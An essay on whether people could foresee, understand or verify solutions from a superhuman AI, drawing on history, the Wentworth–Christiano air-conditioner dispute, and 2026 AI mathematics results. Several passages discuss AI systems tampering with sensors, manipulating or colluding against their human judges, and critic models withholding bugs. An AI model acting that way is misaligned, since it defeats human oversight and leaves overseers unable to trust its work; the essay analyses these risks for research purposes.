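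Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many expert claims of impossibility held up and how many failed. Such a count would have to start from a complete set, such as every claim of impossibility in one journal over twenty years, and sort the claims by the kind of argument behind them. Until someone does that, we can learn from history that limits experts were confident about sometimes fail, and roughly how, but not how often.

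### What Roger Bacon foresaw

The householder can wish for a cooler house without knowing how to design an air conditioner. People have often described what a machine would do centuries before anyone knew how to build it. In a passage that Clarke quotes, the 13th-century English friar Roger Bacon wrote that people might build great ships steered by one man, chariots that moved at incredible speed without animals, a flying instrument, and machines for walking on the sea bed.

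Clarke overstates slightly when he says that everything in the passage has come true. Bacon correctly predicted that people would fly in machines, but he was wrong about how the machines would work. His flyer sits in the machine and beats the air with artificial wings like a bird's, whereas airliners have fixed wings.

Bacon described fast ships and self-moving chariots more than five hundred years before 1800. This also counts against Newcomb's claim that the wisest person of 1800, asked to imagine the coming century, would have listed flying machines but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. Bacon didn't mention anything like a telephone in the same passage, though. It may be easier to foresee improvements to things people already do, such as travelling, than entirely new activities.

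This suggests that a better way to think about what a superhuman system might achieve is to list outcomes that somebody might want, rather than designs we can imagine. People who list designs will miss the air conditioner, but they have a good chance of including a cool house if they list outcomes. The list is still not an upper bound, because it will omit some outcomes, and it may also include impossible ones. Bacon himself hoped that alchemy would produce gold and greatly lengthen human life.

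### The Spanish conquests

Arguments about superhuman AI often cite historical conquests as well as inventions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 soldiers, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

The Aztecs had never seen horses, guns or steel swords, and at first they could not have listed what the Spaniards might do. In that respect the Spaniards resembled an uncontainable opponent. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* records what a writer on AI risk expected to find before studying the history. The writer gave an 80 per cent chance that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics noticeably less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones, and a 65 per cent chance that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, such as not considering that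 Cortés might kidnap the emperor. These are guesses about what the histories would show, not findings, but they distinguish a lack of information from a lack of shrewdness.

Several other causes of the Spanish conquests had little to do with either. Smallpox killed a large part of the population, including an Aztec emperor, and the Spaniards neither planned the epidemic nor understood it. Tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, fought beside Cortés. The Aztecs knew why, since they had been at war with Tlaxcala for decades. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war. The Spaniards' ships and steel came from centuries of work by other people, so having them didn't show that the Spaniards were more intelligent.

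The Aztecs also learned from watching the Spaniards for months, and in the summer of 1520 they drove them out of Tenochtitlan, inflicting heavy losses. They still lost the siege of 1521, although they had already faced Spanish weapons in battle. They might therefore have lost even if somebody had explained every Spanish weapon to them in 1519. If so, the conquest is mainly evidence about superior force, disease and alliances, and only weak evidence about whether people can recognise a strategy in advance.

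According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers vague theory illustrated with long parables and analogies instead of evidence. All three have a stake in the dispute, since they work on AI and say that critics accuse them of endangering the world. Their complaint is fair about probabilities, which hand-picked cases can't supply. But one real case of a weaker side failing to recognise a winning plan is enough to show that such failures are possible.

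### Knowledge, intelligence and time

The householder is no less clever than the engineers who designed the air conditioner, so the story shows what several more centuries of knowledge can do, but not that a more intelligent system would have that knowledge.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that this strengthens their case. If people with the same brains can become incomprehensible to one another, a better mind should become incomprehensible to them more easily, and a faster one could do centuries of thinking in a short time. But people gained much of this knowledge by building things and watching them fail. *Contra EY*, an essay that questions whether an AI could defeat humanity without trial and error, notes that 36 years passed between the first synthesis of messenger RNA and the first mass-produced vaccine based on it. LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for lighting. The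 essay also acknowledges the obvious objection that human researchers are slow and have to sleep.

We can separate the two parts of the delay. If a project needs T₁ years of thinking and T₂ years of experiments that nobody can hurry, a mind that thinks k times as fast will finish in

T₁/k + T₂ years.

An extremely fast mind could have cut the 36 years to just under four if nine-tenths of them had been spent thinking, but to no less than 18 if half had been spent on experiments. Nobody knows the right split, and some of the delay was not research at all, because companies also needed money and permission to sell. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments, so even T₂ is not fixed. Still, anyone who compares an AI with visitors from nine centuries ahead should explain how it would get that far ahead. An engineer of the 1830s could have understood the sketch, and people today are unlikely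 to be baffled by a design that is only ten years early.

Carrying out a strategy takes tools as well as knowledge. Clarke describes how Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the 19th century but couldn't complete his engine because nobody could make parts precisely enough.

The other major difference is that we know much more about the rules than the householder did. He had no quantitative theory of heat, so he could not derive a limit. An engineer today can calculate the least power that any air conditioner will need for a given job. Even in 1901, scientists could not explain some basic facts about matter under ordinary conditions. Newcomb wrote that they did not know how molecules were built, and two years later he marvelled at a substance that gave off heat with no visible source. Physics now explains both. Its main open questions, such as the nature of dark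 matter and how gravity behaves at extremely high energies, concern conditions far from those in a house or a factory.

Sceptics will point out that physicists in 1890 also thought the foundations were secure, just before X-rays were discovered in 1895. This is a useful warning, but those physicists had less reason for confidence than we do. They couldn't explain why the Sun had shone for so long or why each element had its own colours, and both puzzles concerned things that anyone could see. We should give some probability to another surprise of that size, but much less than they should have given.

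A better reply is that people can know every relevant law and still not know what follows from them. Thompson's chip needed no new physics, and the shoulder hit that puzzled the Go players was legal under the ordinary rules of Go. A chemist who sees the formula of an untested drug can name every atom in it and knows the laws those atoms obey, but she usually can't tell whether the drug will cure anybody.

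## Whether an unfamiliar solution can be explained and checked

Understanding a solution and checking it are separate abilities, and people might have only one of them when a superhuman system produces the solution. For example, a chemist who can't predict whether a drug will work can still give it to patients and count how many recover. If enough do, she will know that the drug works without knowing why.

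### Ideas that people might never grasp

The householder could have learned the physics he lacked, so his story does not support Vinge's belief that people would be like goldfish beside a superhuman mind. The British philosopher Colin McGinn made that kind of belief precise in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys understand things that rats can't, and people understand things that monkeys can't, so McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can understand everything. His own candidate for something people can't understand was the property that links the brain to consciousness. He thought this property was not miraculous and that a different kind of mind might be able to understand it.

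The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains are computers, and people can use theirs to explain things that evolution never prepared them for, such as why stars shine.
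3. Another mind could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with paper and machines.
4. So people can understand anything that any mind can explain.

Computer scientists accept the first step, but it gets Deutsch less than he needs. Imagine a clerk who works through the program of a superhuman mind by hand, storing the intermediate results in a warehouse full of paper. If he lived long enough, he would write down a correct answer that the superhuman mind understood. He himself would have learned only how to follow the rules. This is why Arbital treats simulation with external storage as a trivial exception when it asks whether some ideas are closed to people. (The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.)

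Deutsch also distinguishes understanding from rule-following, so his case depends on the second step. People's success in explaining stars and atoms is good evidence that they can understand a great deal. It doesn't show that they can understand everything, because people would have trouble listing the theories they can't grasp. McGinn's comparison with animals is not decisive either, because monkeys don't build theories at all, and people may have crossed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything.

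The claim that people cannot be taught to understand a solution sets an upper bound on how much any teaching could raise their estimate of its value. One successful lesson would refute the claim for that solution, but even a hundred failed lessons would not prove it, because a better teacher might succeed.

Large language models are one place to look for closed ideas. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) separate ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of from distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They suspect that language models use some of the second kind, partly because there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. They argue this for an idealised model with infinitely many internal states, but a finite example shows the same thing. A state made of 100 on–off values has 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Each property corresponds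 to a set of these settings, so there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ properties, and most of them would take about 10³⁰ binary digits to describe.

But a trained model can't use most of those properties. Its program and stored numbers determine every distinction it draws. Together they are a finite description of those distinctions, though nobody would call them an explanation. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether models use distinctions that people can't express. They point out that researchers could locate such a distinction, alter it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means. Thompson was in that position when he knew which cells his circuit needed but not how it kept time.

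### Explanations that take too long

An explanation can also be too long for a person to read, even if every sentence is easy. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reads 1.2 billion words in a 40-year career, so an explanation of 12 billion words would take ten careers. A person who examined one position a second would need about three million years to go through the 10¹⁴ positions in the checkers search.

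Ten people could divide the 12 billion words among themselves, but then none of them would know the whole explanation. Mathematics already has a similar case in the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles, and very few people have ever understood all of it well.

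People usually have to make decisions much sooner than the end of a career. An official with one working week to approve a plan can read about 600,000 words. If she would need a two-year biology course to follow the plan, she is in no better a position than the householder with his sketch, even though she could eventually understand all of it. Deutsch could therefore be entirely right about what people can understand in principle, and people could still be unable to judge a system's plans in time to use them.

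### Finding and checking

Checking a solution can be much quicker than finding one. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 10,403. If she tries dividing by the prime numbers in order, she will need 26 divisions to find one that works. If a stranger tells her the answer is 101 and 103, she can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how he found it or trusting him.

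Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the plans of a superhuman system in this way. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation he co-founded, argues along these lines:

1. A plan produces its real consequences only by passing through the world, which people know incompletely.
2. If the plan achieves something that people could not have achieved themselves, the system knows at least one thing they don't, namely that these actions lead to this result.
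3. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.
4. So they can't tell by inspecting it whether its consequences will be good.

He adds that no plan is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to end the danger from AI. But he thinks ordinary human science might overcome the difficulties with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The weak point in the argument is the move from the second step to the third. The woman with 10,403 didn't know the answer was 101 × 103 either, but she knew enough arithmetic to confirm it. Whether people know enough to test an answer they didn't already have depends on the domain.

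Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". But in a footnote, he lists ways AI oversight could fail. A system might tamper with sensors by a method so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise it even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. Some bad actions might also have no noticeable consequences for many years.

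John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), thinks checking fails for far more ordinary things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and flip-flops. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't know what to look for when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix the flaws. He expects people to have the same trouble when they ask AI systems to do alignment research for them.

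Much of this dispute comes from two different claims. One is that checking a solution is easier than finding it, and the other is that checking is not always easy. A shopper can easily tell that a bottle doesn't leak, even though she couldn't have made one herself, but she may have no idea whether the plastic will crack in a year. Wentworth's household goods are evidence for the second claim but have little bearing on the first. One reader replied that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. He also pointed out that somebody could improve almost anything with enough effort, so the existence of a better version doesn't show that the buyer chose badly.

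### An air conditioner in a bedroom

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued in detail about portable air conditioners with a single hose. Such a machine draws air from the room, cools part of it, heats the rest and blows the hot part out of the window. Warm air then leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer feels the cold air and gives the machine five stars, without realizing that it also causes warm air to come in elsewhere. Wentworth thought a second hose, which brings in outdoor air for the machine to heat, would make a dramatic difference. The extra hose costs about $20, while the machines cost $300 to $500.

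Christiano expected a smaller effect and gave a formula for it. The air that leaves carries away heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. The fraction of the cooling that a one-hose machine wastes is therefore

(outdoor temperature − room temperature) / (exhaust temperature − room temperature).

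He estimated the loss at 25 to 30 per cent on a typical hot day. If that is right, two hoses would keep the room 33 to 43 per cent further below the outdoor temperature than one hose would.

He could also cite official efficiency ratings and a professional reviewer's tests. But Wentworth found that 80 per cent of the official rating came from conditions where the outdoor air was only 1.6 °C warmer than the room, so the leak would hardly matter. The reviewer had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine.

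In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth announced a test before running it. He would run his own one-hose air conditioner in a closed bedroom, with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and measure how far the room fell below the outdoor temperature. He was about 90 per cent sure that the second hose would increase this difference by at least half, and his best guess was that it would double the difference. Because he had picked the example himself, he admitted that a success would only weakly support his wider views and that a failure would count more heavily against them.

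He published the measurements in June 2022 in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*:

| Fan setting | Below outdoors, one hose | Below outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.4 °C | 12.6 °C | 10% |
| High | 10.4 °C | 12.3 °C | 19% |
| Machine off | 7.3 °C | – | – |

Both men had predicted too large an effect. This may be because the room was 7.3 °C cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off (bottom row). Wentworth suspected that neighbouring rooms kept the bedroom cool, or that an hour was too short for it to warm up. When he compared the results for the high fan setting with the switched-off room instead of the outdoor air, one hose had cooled the room by 1.4 °C and two hoses by 2.8 °C, which matched his original guess. Christiano's formula also gave a large loss once Wentworth put in the real temperatures, because the exhaust was only about 37 °C. With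 the room at 19.1 °C and outdoor air at 29.4 °C, a one-hose machine would waste about 57 per cent of its cooling.

Wentworth told readers to be suspicious of his analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data, and several questioned it. One noticed that the outdoor air had been cooler during the switched-off test. Correcting for that reduced the advantage of two hoses to about 60 per cent on the high setting and 30 per cent on the low one. Another reader modelled the flow of heat into the room and found two hoses nearly twice as good. A third said each test should have lasted more than a day, because a building takes about that long to respond to a change in temperature. Christiano said the experiment hardly changed his mind. But after allowing for moisture in the incoming air, he raised his estimate of the loss from using one hose to between 35 and 40 per cent, which would make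 two hoses 54 to 67 per cent better.

Readers also disputed whether people who bought one-hose machines were making a mistake. One reader knew about the two-hose design but bought a one-hose machine because it was cheaper and he had to move it every day. He added that a second air path takes up more space in the window and needs another fan, which makes more noise. A Dutch reader found that only 3 of 694 models at a large online shop had two hoses, in a country where people may need cooling for a few days a year.

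Anyone could have told within minutes that Wentworth's air conditioner blew cold air, but two well-informed people with a formula, published ratings and thermometer readings couldn't settle how much a $20 part would have improved it. This supports Wentworth's view that checking how good a solution is can be much harder than checking that it works at all. It is one improvised test in one bedroom, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

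Christiano's first calculation had ignored the warm air that would have leaked into the house anyway. He hadn't thought of this himself but accepted it after a reader explained it, and he saw this as a small example of an idea being easier to check than to find.

### Proofs, drugs and policies

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that mathematicians establish claims by proof and scientists by experiment. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by a permitted rule. A simple program can check every line, even if the proof is too long or strange for anyone to follow. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure the proof establishes the claim they intended.

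Nobody can check a drug this way, because there is no complete list of what it might do inside a body. The chemist could ask a system to prove that the drug is safe, but the proof would be about a model of the body, so the difference between v′(s) and v(s) would arise again. She therefore needs a trial. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent, she needs nearly 400 patients in each of two groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard.

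Rare harms are harder to exclude. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could be injured.

A government that wants to test a policy often has only one country to try it on and no comparison group. The effects may take decades to appear, and by then many other things will have changed. Some trials are also dangerous in themselves, unlike the householder's test of switching on an air conditioner and feeling the air. Nobody can safely find out what a new virus does by releasing it.

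Even a clear result may not show who did good work. A reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the product has a 37 per cent chance of working. When it fails, the chance that any particular worker's part was faulty is still less than 2 per cent, so the failure tells a worker almost nothing about her own part.

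How hard a claim is to check depends on its form as well as its subject. One working break-in proves that a program has a security hole, and a programmer can usually confirm it quickly. To prove that the program has no hole, she has to account for every possible input. If the input is 64 binary digits long, a computer that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A buyer can often avoid this problem by refusing any program that is too tangled to verify and asking for a simpler one, but he then gives up every solution that has no version simple enough to verify.

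Forecasts are easy to check even when nobody can explain them. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing about gravity, and anyone could check their predictions by watching the sky. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) compares these astronomers with modern neural networks that forecast the weather without an explicit theory of how air moves. The paper also suggests that future systems might make discoveries with new kinds of mathematics that they can share with one another but can't explain to people. People might then struggle to tell that a discovery had happened. The paper proposes looking for a sudden gain in how compactly a system can represent its predictions, but that would only show people where to look for a discovery.

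### When the explainer supplies the facts

The householder needs facts about pressure and boiling before he can judge the air conditioner. If he can get them only from the person trying to sell it to him, a convincing explanation may be very weak evidence that it works.

Suppose the householder thinks an unfamiliar machine has a 50 per cent chance of being good. An honest but fallible teacher gives a convincing explanation for 95 per cent of good machines and, by mistake, for 30 per cent of bad ones. If the teacher convinces him, the householder should raise his estimate to 76 per cent. A skilled salesman can give a convincing explanation for 95 per cent of machines of either kind. The householder will feel just as sure after hearing the salesman, but he should keep his estimate at 50 per cent.

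He can partly protect himself by testing facts such as whether air heats up when squeezed, because the salesman cannot influence the result. King notes more generally that nature, unlike a rival in business or war, does not try to deceive experimenters.

But testing each statement won't reveal what the salesman has left out. Many refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases, and some families died when the pipes leaked. A salesman could have explained compression and evaporation accurately, and the householder could have confirmed each statement, without either of them mentioning that the gas was poisonous.

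A second adviser who gains by finding faults could point out a problem that the first one left out. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives the example of a large body of code written by a language model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once another model points to it. This method relies twice on checking being easier than finding, because the critic checks the program and people then check only the critic's objections. But the critic can't prove that it has found every bug. If it reports ten real bugs, it may still have missed or withheld an eleventh.

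Yudkowsky expects AI systems that can do world-changing research to be equally able to manipulate the people who judge them, and to cooperate with one another when it suits them. Christiano replies that developers will train the systems mainly for research and give them research tools, so they may well become superhuman at research before they do at persuasion. He also thinks developers can select AI critics for raising good objections, whatever the critics might prefer. Whether research or persuasion comes first matters a lot, because a critic is useful only while people can tell a good objection from a merely persuasive one.

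### Strategies that people learned from a machine

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen in human groups when people can easily see that a machine's strategy works. In the experiment, 1,155 paid participants, recruited online, played a puzzle. Each player made ten moves along the links of a network, and each link gave between −50 and +400 points. Players could see only the links that led out of their current position.

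A cautious player could collect 200 points on every move, for a total of 2,000. But players could reach the 400-point links only by first accepting at least three losses. Someone who lost 50 points three times and then gained 400 seven times would score 2,650. The researchers chose this design because people tend to avoid immediate losses.

The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of a program that had discovered the better strategy after about five minutes of training. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous one, picked one to learn from, watched that player solve four networks and copied the moves. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones. Nobody saw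 the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

In the all-human groups, one player out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that player. It spread much more easily from the machines. In the first generation of learners, 90 per cent chose a machine to learn from, and they scored about 405 points more than learners in the all-human groups. The lead had shrunk to about 229 points by the last generation, long after the machines had gone. People in 9 of the 15 mixed groups used the strategy in every generation, and the other 6 groups lost it.

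Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery will last in a human population under three conditions:

- people are unlikely to find it themselves;
- they can learn it and pass it on;
- they can see that it does better.

Their pilot studies failed when strategies were simple enough for people to discover without help, and when they required long, exact sequences of moves that people couldn't learn. The third condition also mattered in a computer simulation, where a strategy that was hard to discover survived if learners copied the best performer but not if they copied someone at random.

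This is encouraging evidence about learning, but the players did not need to recognise the strategy in advance because they saw true scores before they chose a teacher. Those scores measured exactly what the players wanted, and someone choosing between two economic policies has no such scores. Although the strategy could be stated in one sentence, six of the fifteen groups lost it within a few generations. Each player spent about a quarter of an hour on the study.

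### How to tell whether people have understood

Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to describe their strategy in writing. In the mixed groups, about 30 to 50 per cent of each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Players did not see the previous generation's descriptions, so they had worked out the rule from watching moves. But people can state a rule without being able to use it, or the reverse.

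The British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a more practical test in 1988. He distinguished three standards for machine learning. A program meets the weak standard if it improves with more data, and the strong standard if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if people can also use that statement to improve their own performance.

Researchers can turn this into an experiment with two groups. One studies the data alone, and the other studies the same data with the machine's explanation. Both then solve new problems without the machine. If D is the average score of the first group and E that of the second, the explanation passes when

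E > D.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues found that people who failed to learn a concept about relationships from examples could apply it once they saw the definition that a program had learned. So people can easily use some ideas that they would struggle to discover themselves.

The AlphaZero study with grandmasters lacked the first of these groups, so it can't serve as such a test. Brinkmann and colleagues included a comparison, but their machines supplied moves to copy but no explicit statement, so their result does not meet Michie's full standard.

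An explanation can pass the test and still leave most of the machine's skill untaught, as it would if people scored 40 per cent from the data and 55 per cent with the explanation, while the machine scored 95 per cent. People can also pass by learning a rule without understanding why it works. In about 9 per cent of the networks that Brinkmann and colleagues generated, always taking the best immediate reward would have beaten always seeking losses, and they left those networks out. On those networks, a player who understood that losses were worthwhile only as a route to larger rewards might have noticed when the larger rewards were missing, while a player who had merely learned to take losses would have continued to take them.

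## Which machine discoveries of 2025 and 2026 people have understood

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians had to work out whether the solutions were right and why they worked. Physicists and engineers have faced the same task with computer-generated designs. In each case we can ask whether people foresaw the solution, whether anyone checked it, how long the check took, and whether experts can now explain why it works.

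### Dots an inch apart

The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one inch apart. Nine dots spaced one inch apart in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A very large grid gives about two pairs per dot.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős did better with a finer grid. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, each dot has partners five steps away along its row and column, and also three steps one way and four steps the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most dots then have 12 partners, which makes about six pairs per dot. Larger grids with carefully chosen spacings give more, but the number of pairs per dot grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat these grids, and most experts agreed with him.

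In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal language models had found a better arrangement. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as the flattened shadow of a grid in a higher-dimensional space. A much simpler example shows how such a shadow can help. Suppose you pick ten directions on the sheet, start from one dot, and mark every point you can reach by taking one-inch steps in some of those directions, using each at most once. If no two sets of directions lead to the same point, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dots, which are the shadow of the corners of a ten-dimensional cube. Each dot has at least ten partners an inch away, so there are at least 5,120 pairs, or at least five per dot. The model's grid was far more elaborate, with special symmetries that put even more pairs at the same distance.

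OpenAI privately asked several mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin, to check the proof. OpenAI announced the result about two weeks after giving the model the question, so the check took less time than that. The mathematicians saw an edited version of the model's reasoning but not the original output.

The experts who studied the answer could also explain it. Sawin soon used the model's idea to find a better arrangement, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a summary would be. The tools already existed, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Nobody can test that now, but most of them had been trying to prove Erdős right.

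Erdős's conjecture was an unproven upper bound on what could be achieved. Mathematicians proved a higher bound in 1984, showing that n dots can never have more than a fixed multiple of n^(4/3) pairs. The new arrangement exceeds the conjectured bound but not the proven one. AI systems have since challenged other widely assumed limits, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions candidate refutations of one about how fast programs can solve certain problems.

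### A short proof that people had missed

A graph is a set of dots joined by lines called edges. In the 1970s several mathematicians independently proposed the cycle double cover conjecture. It says that if a graph has no edge that is the only link between two parts, we can choose loops in the graph so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. (No loop can use an edge that is the only link.) The conjecture is easy to prove for a graph we can draw on paper without crossing lines, because each edge then has a region on either side, and the outlines of the regions, including the one outside the drawing, cover every edge twice. The hard cases are the graphs we can't draw this way.

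In July 2026 OpenAI released a proof by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of its language model that ran 64 agents in parallel. The work took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed and not to answer that the problem was still open. Some of the agents were assigned to check the others' proofs for errors.

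Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof short and elementary and thought somebody could have found it in the 1980s. He traced its main ideas back to at least a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper did not cite. He guessed that people had tried the natural way of labelling the graph, seen it fail and given up, whereas the model kept trying small variations. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the proof as a combination of methods that people had already tried.

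So mathematicians expected the theorem and had most of what they needed to prove it, but missed one step. Bloom could explain the proof soon after its release, although other mathematicians had not yet finished checking it when he gave his assessment. He expects more cases like this but warns that they are probably a small proportion of open problems.

### What Lean guarantees

Experts could judge both of those results by reading them. For longer proofs, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow by the rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

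Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. That proof had about 500,000 lines and was written in an older system. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days.

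If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. But that statement may not be the intended theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If it is written in Lean for "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

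A Lean expert would notice that mistake at once, but others are harder to find, especially if the author is trying to hide them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a programmer can redefine numbers or basic operations so that a statement only looks like a famous theorem. Long definitions cause trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up more than 10,000 pages. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considered Axiom's success in proving the statement the best evidence that it was right.

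As with any machine-checked proof, people may also know that the theorem is true without being able to follow the argument.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, in suitable units, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the main equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The other equation says that the fluid doesn't expand or contract.

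Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, including this one. Its official statement allows four answers:

- A: without an outside force, every smooth flow in unlimited space stays smooth forever.
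- B: the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: in unlimited space, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
- D: the same happens for periodic flows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel almost completely, leaving only a smooth force.

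Genewein and his colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the forced Navier–Stokes problem, whereas Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls it a solution to the prize problem. Both descriptions are correct, because the official wording allows a force in C and D. But the result does not show what happens without a force, so A and C could both be true.

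Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the general approach, which uses an outside force. Córdoba said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that a complete solution would be a big surprise. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI and the same approach to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They released their result just before OpenAI released its own. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had turned to the method after hearing about their work. OpenAI says it heard rumours that somebody had solved a prize problem but did not see the pair's work before they released it.

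About 10,000 OpenAI agents reached a proof roughly 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Hales lists the theorem among completed formal proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it will not consider any solution for the prize until two years after publication. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money.

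Experts could explain at least the strategy behind the related Euler result. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described it after Buckmaster talked him through the main ideas by phone. The solution starts with a broad, slow flow and adds a small, localised ripple. The broad flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the process repeats with a finer ripple. Lean had confirmed the proof, but the language models' English explanation was barely readable, Buckmaster told Scientific American, so he and Alpöge rewrote it one step at a time.

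On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. If correct, their result goes further than OpenAI's. The Hindustan Times reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check one important step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim.

### Seven hundred papers at once

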